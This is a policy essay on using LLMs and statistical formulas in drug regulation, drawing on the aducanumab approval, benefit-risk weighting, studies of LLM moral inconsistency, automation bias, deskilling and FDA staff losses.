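FDA staff disagreed about whether two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, showed that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The clinical reviewers and the head of the neuroscience office thought EMERGE provided persuasive evidence and ENGAGE did not undermine it. The statistical reviewer thought the two trials contradicted each other and the company needed to run another. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain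 and nobody voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway, in June 2021, through a different pathway called accelerated approval. *The trade‑off between faster access and evidentiary certainty* (Forrest, 2025) describes how this pathway, introduced in 1992, trades earlier access for greater uncertainty about benefit. The pathway lets the agency rely on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate here was the reduction of amyloid on brain scans, which both trials had shown. The FDA had not asked its advisers to vote on whether less amyloid would mean slower decline, and three of them resigned in protest.

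Other institutions weighed the same evidence differently. In December 2021 the EMA's medicines committee recommended refusal, citing the conflicting trials, the unproven link between amyloid and patients' symptoms, and abnormalities on brain scans. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the follow-up trial the FDA had required, so the trial never showed whether aducanumab worked.

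Later evidence has supported amyloid reduction as a surrogate endpoint more than it has supported aducanumab itself. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. This makes the FDA's reliance on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though it doesn't show that the evidence at the time was strong enough. The EMA's committee initially recommended refusing lecanemab too, in July 2024, but four months later recommended approving it for a narrower group of patients.

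The participants in the aducanumab dispute may have disagreed about both parts of the formula, the probability of a benefit and the harm from a wrong decision. The statistician seems to have thought a benefit less probable than the clinical reviewers did. Patients with few other treatments might consider a wrongful refusal very harmful, while an insurer would notice the initial price of $56,000 a year and a doctor would notice the brain swelling that scans found in about a third of patients on the high dose. An LLM could have drafted a good case for approval or for refusal, but neither draft would have shown how probable a benefit was, and its assumptions about the harm from each kind of mistake would have been hard to find.

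### The case for formulas

The best evidence against leaving such judgements to experts comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reported the same pattern across nearly 100 studies.

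In one of these studies, psychologists used the results of a personality questionnaire to judge whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A formula that added and subtracted five of the questionnaire's scores was right 70% of the time. The formula did better largely because it always gave the same answer for the same scores, whereas people are swayed by fatigue, recent cases and irrelevant details.

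Experts often reply that a formula can't recognise an exception. Meehl's own example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight but doesn't account for his broken leg. Anyone who has heard about the leg should overrule it. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that professionals who could overrule a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they treated too many cases as exceptions. Biogen's explanation for ENGAGE could have been a valid reason for an exception, like the broken leg, or a mistaken one.

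These findings give reason to doubt that human discretion improves decisions. They apply best where the same kind of case recurs, someone records the same facts each time, and the true outcome becomes known. Some regulatory work fits this description. An agency that inspects thousands of factories learns what its inspectors found, so a formula could well choose inspection targets better than officials do. The same goes for predicting which side-effect reports an assessor will upgrade to "serious".

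A formula fitted to past cases is much less suited to weighing the evidence on a new drug or pesticide. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year for very different diseases, so there may be only a handful of comparable cases for any one disease. The outcome can take decades to appear, as with cancer, or never appear, as with aducanumab. If the FDA rejects a drug, nobody learns how well it would have worked in the patients who never received it. IARC has evaluated about 1,000 agents since 1971, but its verdicts are expert judgements, so a formula fitted to them would predict IARC's verdicts rather than whether an agent causes cancer.

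A formula fitted to past approvals would have the same limitation, and might also reflect whatever else had influenced the agency. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports that measuring outside influence on FDA decisions is complex, so removing that influence from the training data would also be hard.

There is still a case for formulas when outcomes are unknown. Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas, which give every factor equal weight, often predict better than experts. Researchers had also built formulas that copied an expert's usual weighting of the facts, and these often predicted better than the expert because they applied the weighting consistently. An agency could use this finding without knowing any outcomes, for example by fixing in advance how much a failed trial counts against a successful one. But Dawes needed known outcomes to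 show that his formulas predicted better, and an agency without them could show only that its formula was more consistent.

A fixed rule would also have to handle a surprising number of applications with mixed evidence. HCPLive's *1 in 10 FDA approved drugs miss primary end point* reports that 10% of the drugs approved by the FDA from 2018 to 2021 had missed a main goal in a pivotal trial, one of the trials meant to show that the drug works. According to RAPS (2023), the FDA's reasons for approving these 21 drugs included success in another pivotal trial (13 drugs) and a favourable analysis devised after the results were in (7 drugs). A rule that refused every drug with a failed pivotal trial would have stopped all 21. Probably only some of them help patients, and nobody knows which.

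The evidence for formulas also supports LLMs less than it may appear to. The formulas in these studies used a few known factors with fixed weights, and anyone could inspect them. An LLM uses no stated weights and may answer the same question differently on another day, a limitation Musser also mentioned. It therefore lacks the consistency that gave the formulas much of their advantage. Dawes thought that people were good at choosing which facts mattered and bad at combining them. If he was right, it would make sense for experts to choose and code the evidence and for a fixed rule to combine it. An agency that asks an LLM for an overall verdict instead has it do both.

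### How often do two agencies disagree?

How much this matters depends on how common ambiguous cases are, and one rough measure is how often the FDA and EMA reach different verdicts on the same drug. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues from the two agencies compared 107 applications in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020). The agencies agreed on 91% of the applications in their first decisions and on 98% in their final decisions, after companies had resubmitted or asked for another review. When the first decisions differed, it was most often because the agencies disagreed about whether the drug worked.

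By this measure, about one application in ten is hard enough that two experienced agencies initially disagree, and on one in fifty they never agree. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most applications are approved. If each agency independently approved 90% of drugs at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. The agencies also talk to each other, and companies seldom submit a drug they expect both to reject.

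Regulators can also reach the same verdict while disagreeing about the evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined 28 cancer treatments that the EMA approved after the FDA had approved them through a faster procedure. For 19 of them, the EMA used the same pivotal trials but differed from the FDA in at least one part of the analysis, which a comparison of verdicts alone would miss.

Hard cases may also be more common now than in 2014–2016. Salcher-Konrad (2026) writes in *Managing uncertainty in medicines approval* that both agencies increasingly accept non-randomized studies, and surrogate measures in place of direct evidence of benefit. Decisions based on such evidence depend more on how much uncertainty an agency will tolerate. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* cites research suggesting that the FDA tolerates more than the EMA when a trial has no comparison group.

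Tests of AI against past approvals have the same weakness (section 6). A tool that matched the FDA's verdict on 97 of the 107 applications would score 91%, the same as EMA, even if the 10 on which it differed were all the ambiguous ones.

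## Can a machine weigh benefits against harms?

Another trial might have narrowed the disagreement among the FDA's reviewers over aducanumab, but some disagreements would remain after any number of trials. Suppose everyone at an agency accepts that a new arthritis drug frees 2,000 of every 10,000 patients from severe pain and causes fatal strokes in two. The staff still have to decide whether that much relief justifies two deaths, whether it matters that the people who die may not be the ones who got relief, and whose opinion on this should count. The approval threshold in section 7 doesn't help, because people have to agree on how bad each mistake would be before they can calculate it.

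### A table of reasons or a weighted score

Congress has required the FDA to use a structured framework for these assessments since 2012. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance for companies, sets out the table that reviewers fill in. Its four rows cover the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion.

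An LLM could draft much of the evidence column. But the framework has no rule for getting from the rows to the overall conclusion, a step that the FDA says involves "a qualitative, subjective judgment". The agency says it is likely to tolerate less risk when patients have many safer treatments, or when healthy people will take the product to prevent a disease, and may accept more when a serious disease has no treatment, but it does not say how much less or more. Companies may submit numerical analyses that combine benefits and risks, which can inform the FDA's decision but do not determine it.

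The best-known numerical method is multi-criteria decision analysis. The analyst scores each drug on each outcome, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the outcome's importance, and adds the results. In the example below, the weights on benefit and safety add up to 1.

| | Benefit score | Safety score | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
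|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Drug A wins if benefit matters more, and drug B wins if safety does. If *w* is the weight on benefit, the two drugs tie when

0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Two officials who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.6 or 0.9 would therefore choose the same drug, while two who disagree about 0.5 or 0.6 would not. This is a real advantage over the FDA's table, because it shows which disagreements matter.

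The scores contain judgements too. Suppose that a safety score of 1 means no deaths and 0 means 10 deaths per 10,000 patients. Drug A, which causes 7 deaths, scores 0.3, and drug B, which causes 3, scores 0.7. If the analyst sets the bottom of the scale at 30 deaths instead, the safety scores become 0.77 and 0.90. With a weight of 0.4 on benefit and 0.6 on safety, drug A now has the higher overall score, 0.78 to 0.74, because stretching the scale made each death count for a third as much. A careful analyst would adjust the weights to compensate, but an official who sees only "safety: 0.6" can't tell whether the analyst did.

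Adding the scores also assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any harm, which some people would deny. Ranking the drugs doesn't determine which ones the FDA should approve. The agency could approve both and let patients choose, and those who put a weight above 0.57 on benefit could then take drug A.

A spreadsheet can do all of this arithmetic, so automating it requires no AI. The weights are the hard part.

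### Taking the weights from patients

One proposal is to ask the people who will take the product how they weigh its benefits against its harms. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers show people pairs of imaginary treatments that differ in several ways, ask which they prefer, and work out from many choices how much each feature matters.

The FDA used such a study when it considered the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that treats obesity by sending electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. According to RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, the organization's researchers surveyed 540 obese adults about the benefits, harms and other features of weight-loss devices. RTI International and the FDA used the answers to estimate the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight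 loss that would make a device's risks worthwhile.

Maestro was a close case. In its main trial, patients with the working device were supposed to lose at least 10% more of their excess weight than the control group, but did not. Most of the FDA's outside advisers still supported approval in June 2014. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that these supporters cited the trial's success on its safety goal and the weight some patients had lost. The FDA approved the device in January 2015. In its announcement, reprinted by Nutrition Insight, the agency said it had considered the trial, the advisers' recommendation and the survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect.

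RTI International, which ran the study, calls this the first time a patient preference study affected the approval of a new device. RTI had a reason to stress the study's importance, but it also concedes that nobody can say how much weight the FDA gave it. The agency might have approved the device without it.

A machine could apply such results mechanically. Suppose a survey found that, for the average respondent, each kilogram of weight loss adds 0.1 to the value of a device and each death per 10,000 patients subtracts 0.2. A device that produces 8 kg of weight loss is worth 0.8 before its risks are counted, so the average respondent would accept up to 4 deaths per 10,000. A program could recommend approving such a device if it caused 3 deaths per 10,000 and refusing it if it caused 5.

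Researchers have tried something close to this with medicines. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) weighted trial results for epilepsy drugs by patients' preferences and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the trials alone. Regulators have been slower to use patients' preferences. In interviews for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* (2019), European regulators said that companies seldom submitted preference studies and that agencies did not consider them systematically, while American regulators could name several decisions that had taken them into account. EMA has since endorsed recommendations on how to run these studies, according to *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices* (2025).

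### People who disagree, and questions nobody asked

An average can hide the preferences of most respondents. Suppose two-thirds of the respondents in the invented survey subtract 0.1 for each death per 10,000, and the other third subtract 0.4. The average is still 0.2, but the first group would accept up to 8 deaths per 10,000 for the 8 kg device, and the second only 2. The program would reject a device with 5 deaths per 10,000, although two-thirds of the respondents would want it.

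The program could keep the groups separate, but someone would then have to decide how to handle their disagreement. The FDA's device center has leaned towards letting willing patients choose. In a blog post quoted by JD Supra, it wrote that it may approve a device if "a subset of well-informed patients" would value the benefits more than the risks, and may require a label that defines this group. A label can define the group well when a blood test can identify its members, but no test shows how much a patient fears death, so the policy depends on doctors talking honestly with each patient.

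The FDA would not approve a drug that it expects to do more harm than good in the whole group of intended patients, even if some of them want it and might benefit. This could happen if the drug has serious risks and helps most patients little, and doctors cannot tell in advance whom it will help much. Other people may also bear part of the risk. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people who were never prescribed them. A survey of patients in pain would not capture those people's preferences. A survey of the whole public would include them, but most of the answers would come from people who have never had the disease, and a survey cannot settle which group should be asked.

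New products also bring trade-offs that the survey did not cover. If a weight-loss device permanently dulled patients' sense of taste, a survey about weight loss and death would not measure how much that harm matters to patients. The agency could commission another survey, but designing a good one takes time, and the problem may appear only late in the final trial.

An LLM trained on a great deal of what patients write about their illnesses can estimate in seconds how they would answer, but it is likely to understate how much they differ. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) cites research showing that simulated respondents vary less than real people and exaggerate the majority's view. An agency that relied on them would be likely to miss the minority that accepts more risk, or less, which is often the group it most needs to know about.

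### How steady are LLMs' judgements on moral trade-offs?

An agency could instead let the LLM judge the trade-off directly. At the least, its judgement should not change when someone rewords the question.

A set of weights also implies an order. If an LLM judges harm X worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X, no single scale of badness can reproduce its choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five LLMs for such circles. They described pairs of violations of different moral values, such as causing physical harm or betraying a group, and asked which was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking when the researchers required just over half of the probability to follow it. When they required 90%,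 only 8 sets did, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues note that people show similar reversals. In their tests, the models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use.

Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets hid the problem. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, much like most people's, with physical harm as the worst violation. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. An agency that ran an LLM many times and averaged the results could therefore get plausible weights that the model had not followed in any single case.

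The effect of rewording a case depends on what changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four LLMs, all now old, decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as would change if the same question were asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changing the format of the request had the largest effect. In a smaller sample, the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions, or gave no instructions, and a model gave the same verdict in all three formats only 36% of the time.

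*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, each worded both as a proposal that someone "should" do something and as a proposal that they "should not." A consistent model that agrees with one wording should disagree with the other. Eight American commercial models appeared to accept the action 25% of the time under the first wording and 34% under the second. For four small open models, the rates were 24% and 77%. These figures overstate real approval, because human readers of a sample of answers found that some models had reasoned against the option they picked. The medical dilemmas produced smaller swings than the financial ones, though there were only two of each. A version of Grok that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as one that doesn't.

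Some newer results are more favourable. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers reworded 262 questions, including one about which to rescue from the rain first, a dog in a raincoat or an unframed watercolour. They found no reliable change in four models' answers, though they caution that other rewordings might have an effect.

The experiment closest to a regulator's work involved two patients competing for treatment. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) told four LLMs that patient A had an 85% chance of success and patient B an 82.5% chance, and that successful treatment would give either one about 20 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one, and a year in poor health as less). The expected gain was therefore about 17 years for A and 16.5 for B. The researchers then added one sentence about the patients' backgrounds,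 such as that B had a lower income, either in the same conversation, where the model could see its first answer, or in a new one. In 16 of 32 comparisons, the sentence had a measurably different effect in the two settings, sometimes in opposite directions. Reviewers who use a chat tool will add details both ways without thinking about it, so two of them could get different advice on the same facts.

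Training can make LLMs more consistent, but a consistent model can still be biased. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that after training, the share of verdicts that flipped when the options were swapped fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model still favored whichever party narrated the case 44% of the time, almost as often as before. This bias is worrying in a regulator's tool because the company seeking approval writes the dossier. Including four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, lowering the figure to 27%.

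Hosseini and colleagues found that LLMs' judgements were steady but differed from the public's. They asked 12 LLMs which of two patients should get a kidney when one had damaged their own health, for instance by heavy drinking. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against the public's 4.42. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose at random and called it unfair to decide based on behaviour. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring them closer to the public's choice.

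The models' answers may well be more justified, since addiction and poverty limit how freely people choose their habits. But a health service that used one of these models would have adopted a policy on blame that most people reject and no official chose. Drug approval raises the same kind of question, for example when an agency considers how much risk to allow in a medicine for smokers. An LLM's answers may also reflect a particular attitude to risk, which researchers know little about. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier attempts to measure it as mixed.

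### Who answers for the weights?

Even if the weights were perfectly steady, there would still be an objection about authority. Elections would still be necessary if a program could predict every vote correctly, because they give someone the right to govern as well as reveal what voters want. Similarly, legislators have given certain officials the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. A survey company or an AI developer may know more than those officials about patients' preferences, but nobody has given it that authority.

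People harmed by a decision are also owed an explanation from someone who can be held to it. If the arthritis drug kills a patient, the family can ask the agency why it considered two deaths in 10,000 acceptable. An official can answer, and a legislature can summon that official, demand a replacement or change the law. An LLM can write a sympathetic explanation, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is bad.

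This argument is easy to overstate. Agency officials are not elected, few of them lose their jobs over a bad approval, and courts seldom let anyone question them about their thinking (section 4). The argument also doesn't require a person to do the multiplication. If an official publishes the weights, defends them and remains answerable for the results, a program can apply them much as it might apply an inference guideline (section 1). The family could then see exactly what value the agency had put on a death, which they could not learn from the FDA's table. The argument is therefore much stronger against asking an LLM for an overall verdict, where the weights stay hidden, than against using a published formula.

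Human regulators are a weak standard to compare machines against. Studies of kidney allocation cited by Hosseini and colleagues found that people's preferences are both varied and unstable. The FDA has been trying for years to make its assessments more consistent, a goal it lists in *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*. Two divisions of an agency might value the same harm very differently without realising it.

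A formula could help an agency find cases where its divisions weigh benefits and harms differently, without deciding those cases. If one division prefers a drug like A to one like B, it is acting as though benefit deserves a weight above 0.57. If another division makes the opposite choice for a similar disease, its weight must be lower. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in what patients want, but the agency could ask both divisions to explain their choices.

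Officials also face pressure from companies, patients and politicians. Lobbyists had complained about Makary for months before he left the FDA (section 2). Lobbyists cannot build a personal relationship with a program, and if an agency published the weights it gives to benefits and harms, it could not secretly give deaths less weight to favour one company. But an LLM that works from private instructions may be easier to influence than a person, because one official can rewrite the instructions for every future case. Some FDA advisers resigned over aducanumab's approval, which showed the public how strongly they objected (section 7). An LLM instructed to give side effects less weight would simply produce more favourable assessments, and outsiders could find out why only if the agency published the instructions.

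## Does a person who signs the decision still make it?

Agencies answer many worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision. A signature shows who is responsible for a decision, but the person who signed may have contributed little to it. The division director in section 4 had the authority to require a liver warning. But neither she nor her reviewer knew there was a reason to require one, because an LLM's summary had left out the trial with most of the liver injuries.

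### How control can pass to the tool

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a given answer and adjust it too little. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

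An LLM's draft is relevant to the decision, so a reviewer has good reason to let it influence her. But it will also influence her when it is wrong. If the draft calls a liver risk "low", she may change this to "moderate" when she would have written "serious" without the draft.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to make errors of commission, such as accepting a draft's mistaken statement that a death was unrelated to the drug, and errors of omission, such as not looking into a death because the tool never flagged it. Telling reviewers to be sceptical helps more with errors of commission, because an omission gives them no statement to question.

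*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-protection workers, cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase over-reliance on decision tools, while having to answer to other people reduced it. Drug reviewers do complex work under deadlines, but they also have to defend their conclusions to team leaders and sometimes to outside advisers.

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a tool's advice even when they know it is more accurate than a person's. A reviewer who once found a made-up study in Elsa's output might later ignore a correct warning from it.

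When a tool filters the evidence, the reviewer may have nothing to accept or reject. If she examines only the parts of a dossier that LEXI, the South African tool, scored as high risk, she can't disagree with its low scores because she never considers them.

### Experiments with officials and doctors

The best-known experiments on automation bias among public officials are fairly reassuring. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2023). Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that could contradict it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 members of the general public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None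 of the three groups followed the algorithm significantly more than the human expert.

In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. In that scandal, Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when they wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

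Officials in these experiments trusted an algorithm about as much as an expert, but they could have trusted both too much. The results also apply only partly to drug reviewers, because the participants made quick, hypothetical decisions from a short prediction, while a reviewer spends months on a real application in her own field. Selective trust could still matter in drug review, since a reviewer who already believes that a drug is safe might accept a reassuring summary at once and check an alarming one line by line.

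Familiarity with AI may also affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with help from AI or a person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. If reviewers are similar, over-reliance at an agency may peak soon after staff become comfortable with a new tool. But few participants had any expertise in the task, so the pattern may be weaker among specialists.

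Two experiments from 2025 came closer to a reviewer checking an LLM's work. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had received 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half got sound advice on every case, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 85% on average for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the bad advice lowered the second group's scores on the other three by an average of about 23 points. Every doctor had access to the LLM's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without it.

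In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors to answer simulated patient messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

A drug reviewer has more time than a doctor answering messages, and colleagues read her work. But many of the doctors could have recognised an error from general medical knowledge, while a reviewer often has to open a long trial report to check whether a sentence is true. The planted errors were also in the text the doctors read, whereas a missing trial would not appear in the text a reviewer reads. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with regulatory reviewers.

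### Do people lose the ability to check?

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured whether doctors' skills declined after using AI.

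In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This drop is worrying for such a short period, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or the seasons might explain some of it.

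A larger trial in Norway found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

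| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. The adjusted results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. The trial makes a drop as large as the Polish one less likely, but does not rule out a smaller one. AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

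The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but most of the apparent gain that remained afterwards disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors. They seem to have learned little from using AI. This evidence is weaker, because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. No group trained without AI, so the trial cannot show whether using it slowed the doctors' learning.

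Both studies offer only limited evidence about regulators. A doctor looks for growths many times a week, and researchers can count how many she finds. A reviewer may finish only a few applications a year, and her mistakes can take years to discover, so reviewers could lose considerable skill before their agency noticed. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, warns of "regulatory deskilling", in which reviewers who leave synthesis and analysis to AI become less familiar with the primary evidence and worse at spotting errors. Athni offers no measurements of this, but the concern is reasonable, especially for new reviewers, who may never learn what to look for in a trial report if they have only edited summaries.

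### Could a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide.

He argues, roughly, that a rule requiring human oversight makes a flawed tool look legitimate. In his account, the rule lets an agency use a tool that is too unreliable or too controversial to run alone, as long as a person oversees it. The person misses many of the tool's errors, so it does much of the harm it would have done alone. When the harm comes to light, the agency and the developer can blame the overseer, who had little real control. Without the rule, the agency might have had to prove that the tool was good enough or give it up.

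The FDA's promise that experts verify Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs is open to this criticism, because the agency has not published evidence that they can. The EU's oversight duty (section 4) is open to it too. Green argues that agencies should show that human oversight of a tool works before they rely on it.

People sometimes do catch a tool's mistakes, even without a warning. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied child-protection workers who answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and used a risk score to help decide which to investigate. A technical fault caused the tool to show wrong scores for some calls, and a fully automated system would have acted on those scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

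The workers had their own information, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A reviewer who has read the trial reports is in a similar position, but one who has read only the LLM's summary is not. The reply therefore counts against the claim that oversight is useless, but it does not meet Green's demand for evidence that a particular kind of oversight works. Overriding a tool can also make decisions worse, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl found with professionals who could overrule a formula (section 7), so an agency would have to count both the good advice its staff reject and the bad advice they catch.

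### How long does real checking take?

Suppose a reviewer used to spend two working days, or 16 hours, writing a safety summary, and an LLM now drafts it in six minutes. An FDA official described roughly this kind of saving after the 2025 pilot (section 2). The draft makes 60 factual claims. If it takes five minutes on average to find the source of a claim, read the passage and compare the two, checking all 60 takes five hours. The table also includes the case where she spends another six hours reading the trial reports to see what the draft left out.

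| What the reviewer does | Total time, including drafting | Share of the original 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the draft without checking | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
| Checks 12 of the 60 claims | 1 hour 6 minutes | 7% |
| Checks all 60 claims | 5 hours 6 minutes | 32% |
| Checks all 60 and reads the reports | 11 hours 6 minutes | 69% |

Checking every claim is the most careful option, and it would still save about two-thirds of the original time. It would save no time only if each claim took nearly 16 minutes to check. But an agency that plans its workload around the six minutes leaves no time for checking.

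Checking only a sample of the claims is a weak compromise. If three of the 60 claims are wrong, a random sample of 12 will miss all three about half the time. A reviewer could do better by choosing the claims that matter most, if she can tell which ones those are without reading the reports.

Reviewers have less time for any of this when there are fewer of them. The FDA lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to its own figures in Gingery's *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (2026). In fiscal 2025, its drug center had a net loss of 1,093 employees and its biologics center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, a net loss of 224, RAPS reported. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that by the end of September 2026 the drug center had gained only 10 employees on net, while the biologics center had lost another 36. On 12 November,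 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

FDA staffing shows some signs of recovery. An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that hiring activity was up more than 260% from 2025 and that the agency cared about technical expertise as well as numbers. BioSpace's *FDA hiring 2,200 people to staff up after last year’s DOGE cuts* reports that Michael Davis, who directs the drug center, had said in June that departures there were back to their historical rate. But new staff can't immediately replace the experience the agency has lost. PharmaVoice reports that many managers with decades of service took early retirement. They may have been the people most likely to notice a trial missing from a summary.

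Athni worries that sudden cuts could leave the FDA with Elsa but too few people to verify its output. For example, in a hypothetical division, ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week. Of their 400 total hours, they spend 160 writing ten safety summaries and 240 on everything else. If two reviewers leave, the division has 320 hours for the same work.

The remaining eight reviewers have 320 hours. They need 241 hours if they sign the LLM's drafts unchecked and 291 if they check every claim. If they also read the reports to look for what the LLM left out, they need 351 hours, which is 31 more than they have. Ten reviewers would have had enough time to check the claims and read the reports.

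### A standard from a pharmacy case

In September 2026, the FDA questioned whether doctors had made the judgements recorded in their names. It sent a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy, a Houston company that makes its own versions of popular weight-loss drugs. Pharmacies may customise a medicine for a patient, but the law bars them from regularly making what is essentially a copy of a marketed drug. A version with an added vitamin, for example, is exempt if the prescriber determines that the change makes a significant difference for that particular patient.

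The FDA doubted that prescribers had made such determinations. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* lists the main evidence: some orders contained no determination, others repeated the same rationale word for word, and Empower was making very large amounts. The agency also objected to online platforms that let prescribers choose a statement of significant difference from "pre-selected menu options". It wrote, as quoted in the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA in Flux*, that generating prescriptions this way can "undermine the individualized nature of a prescriber's clinical judgment".

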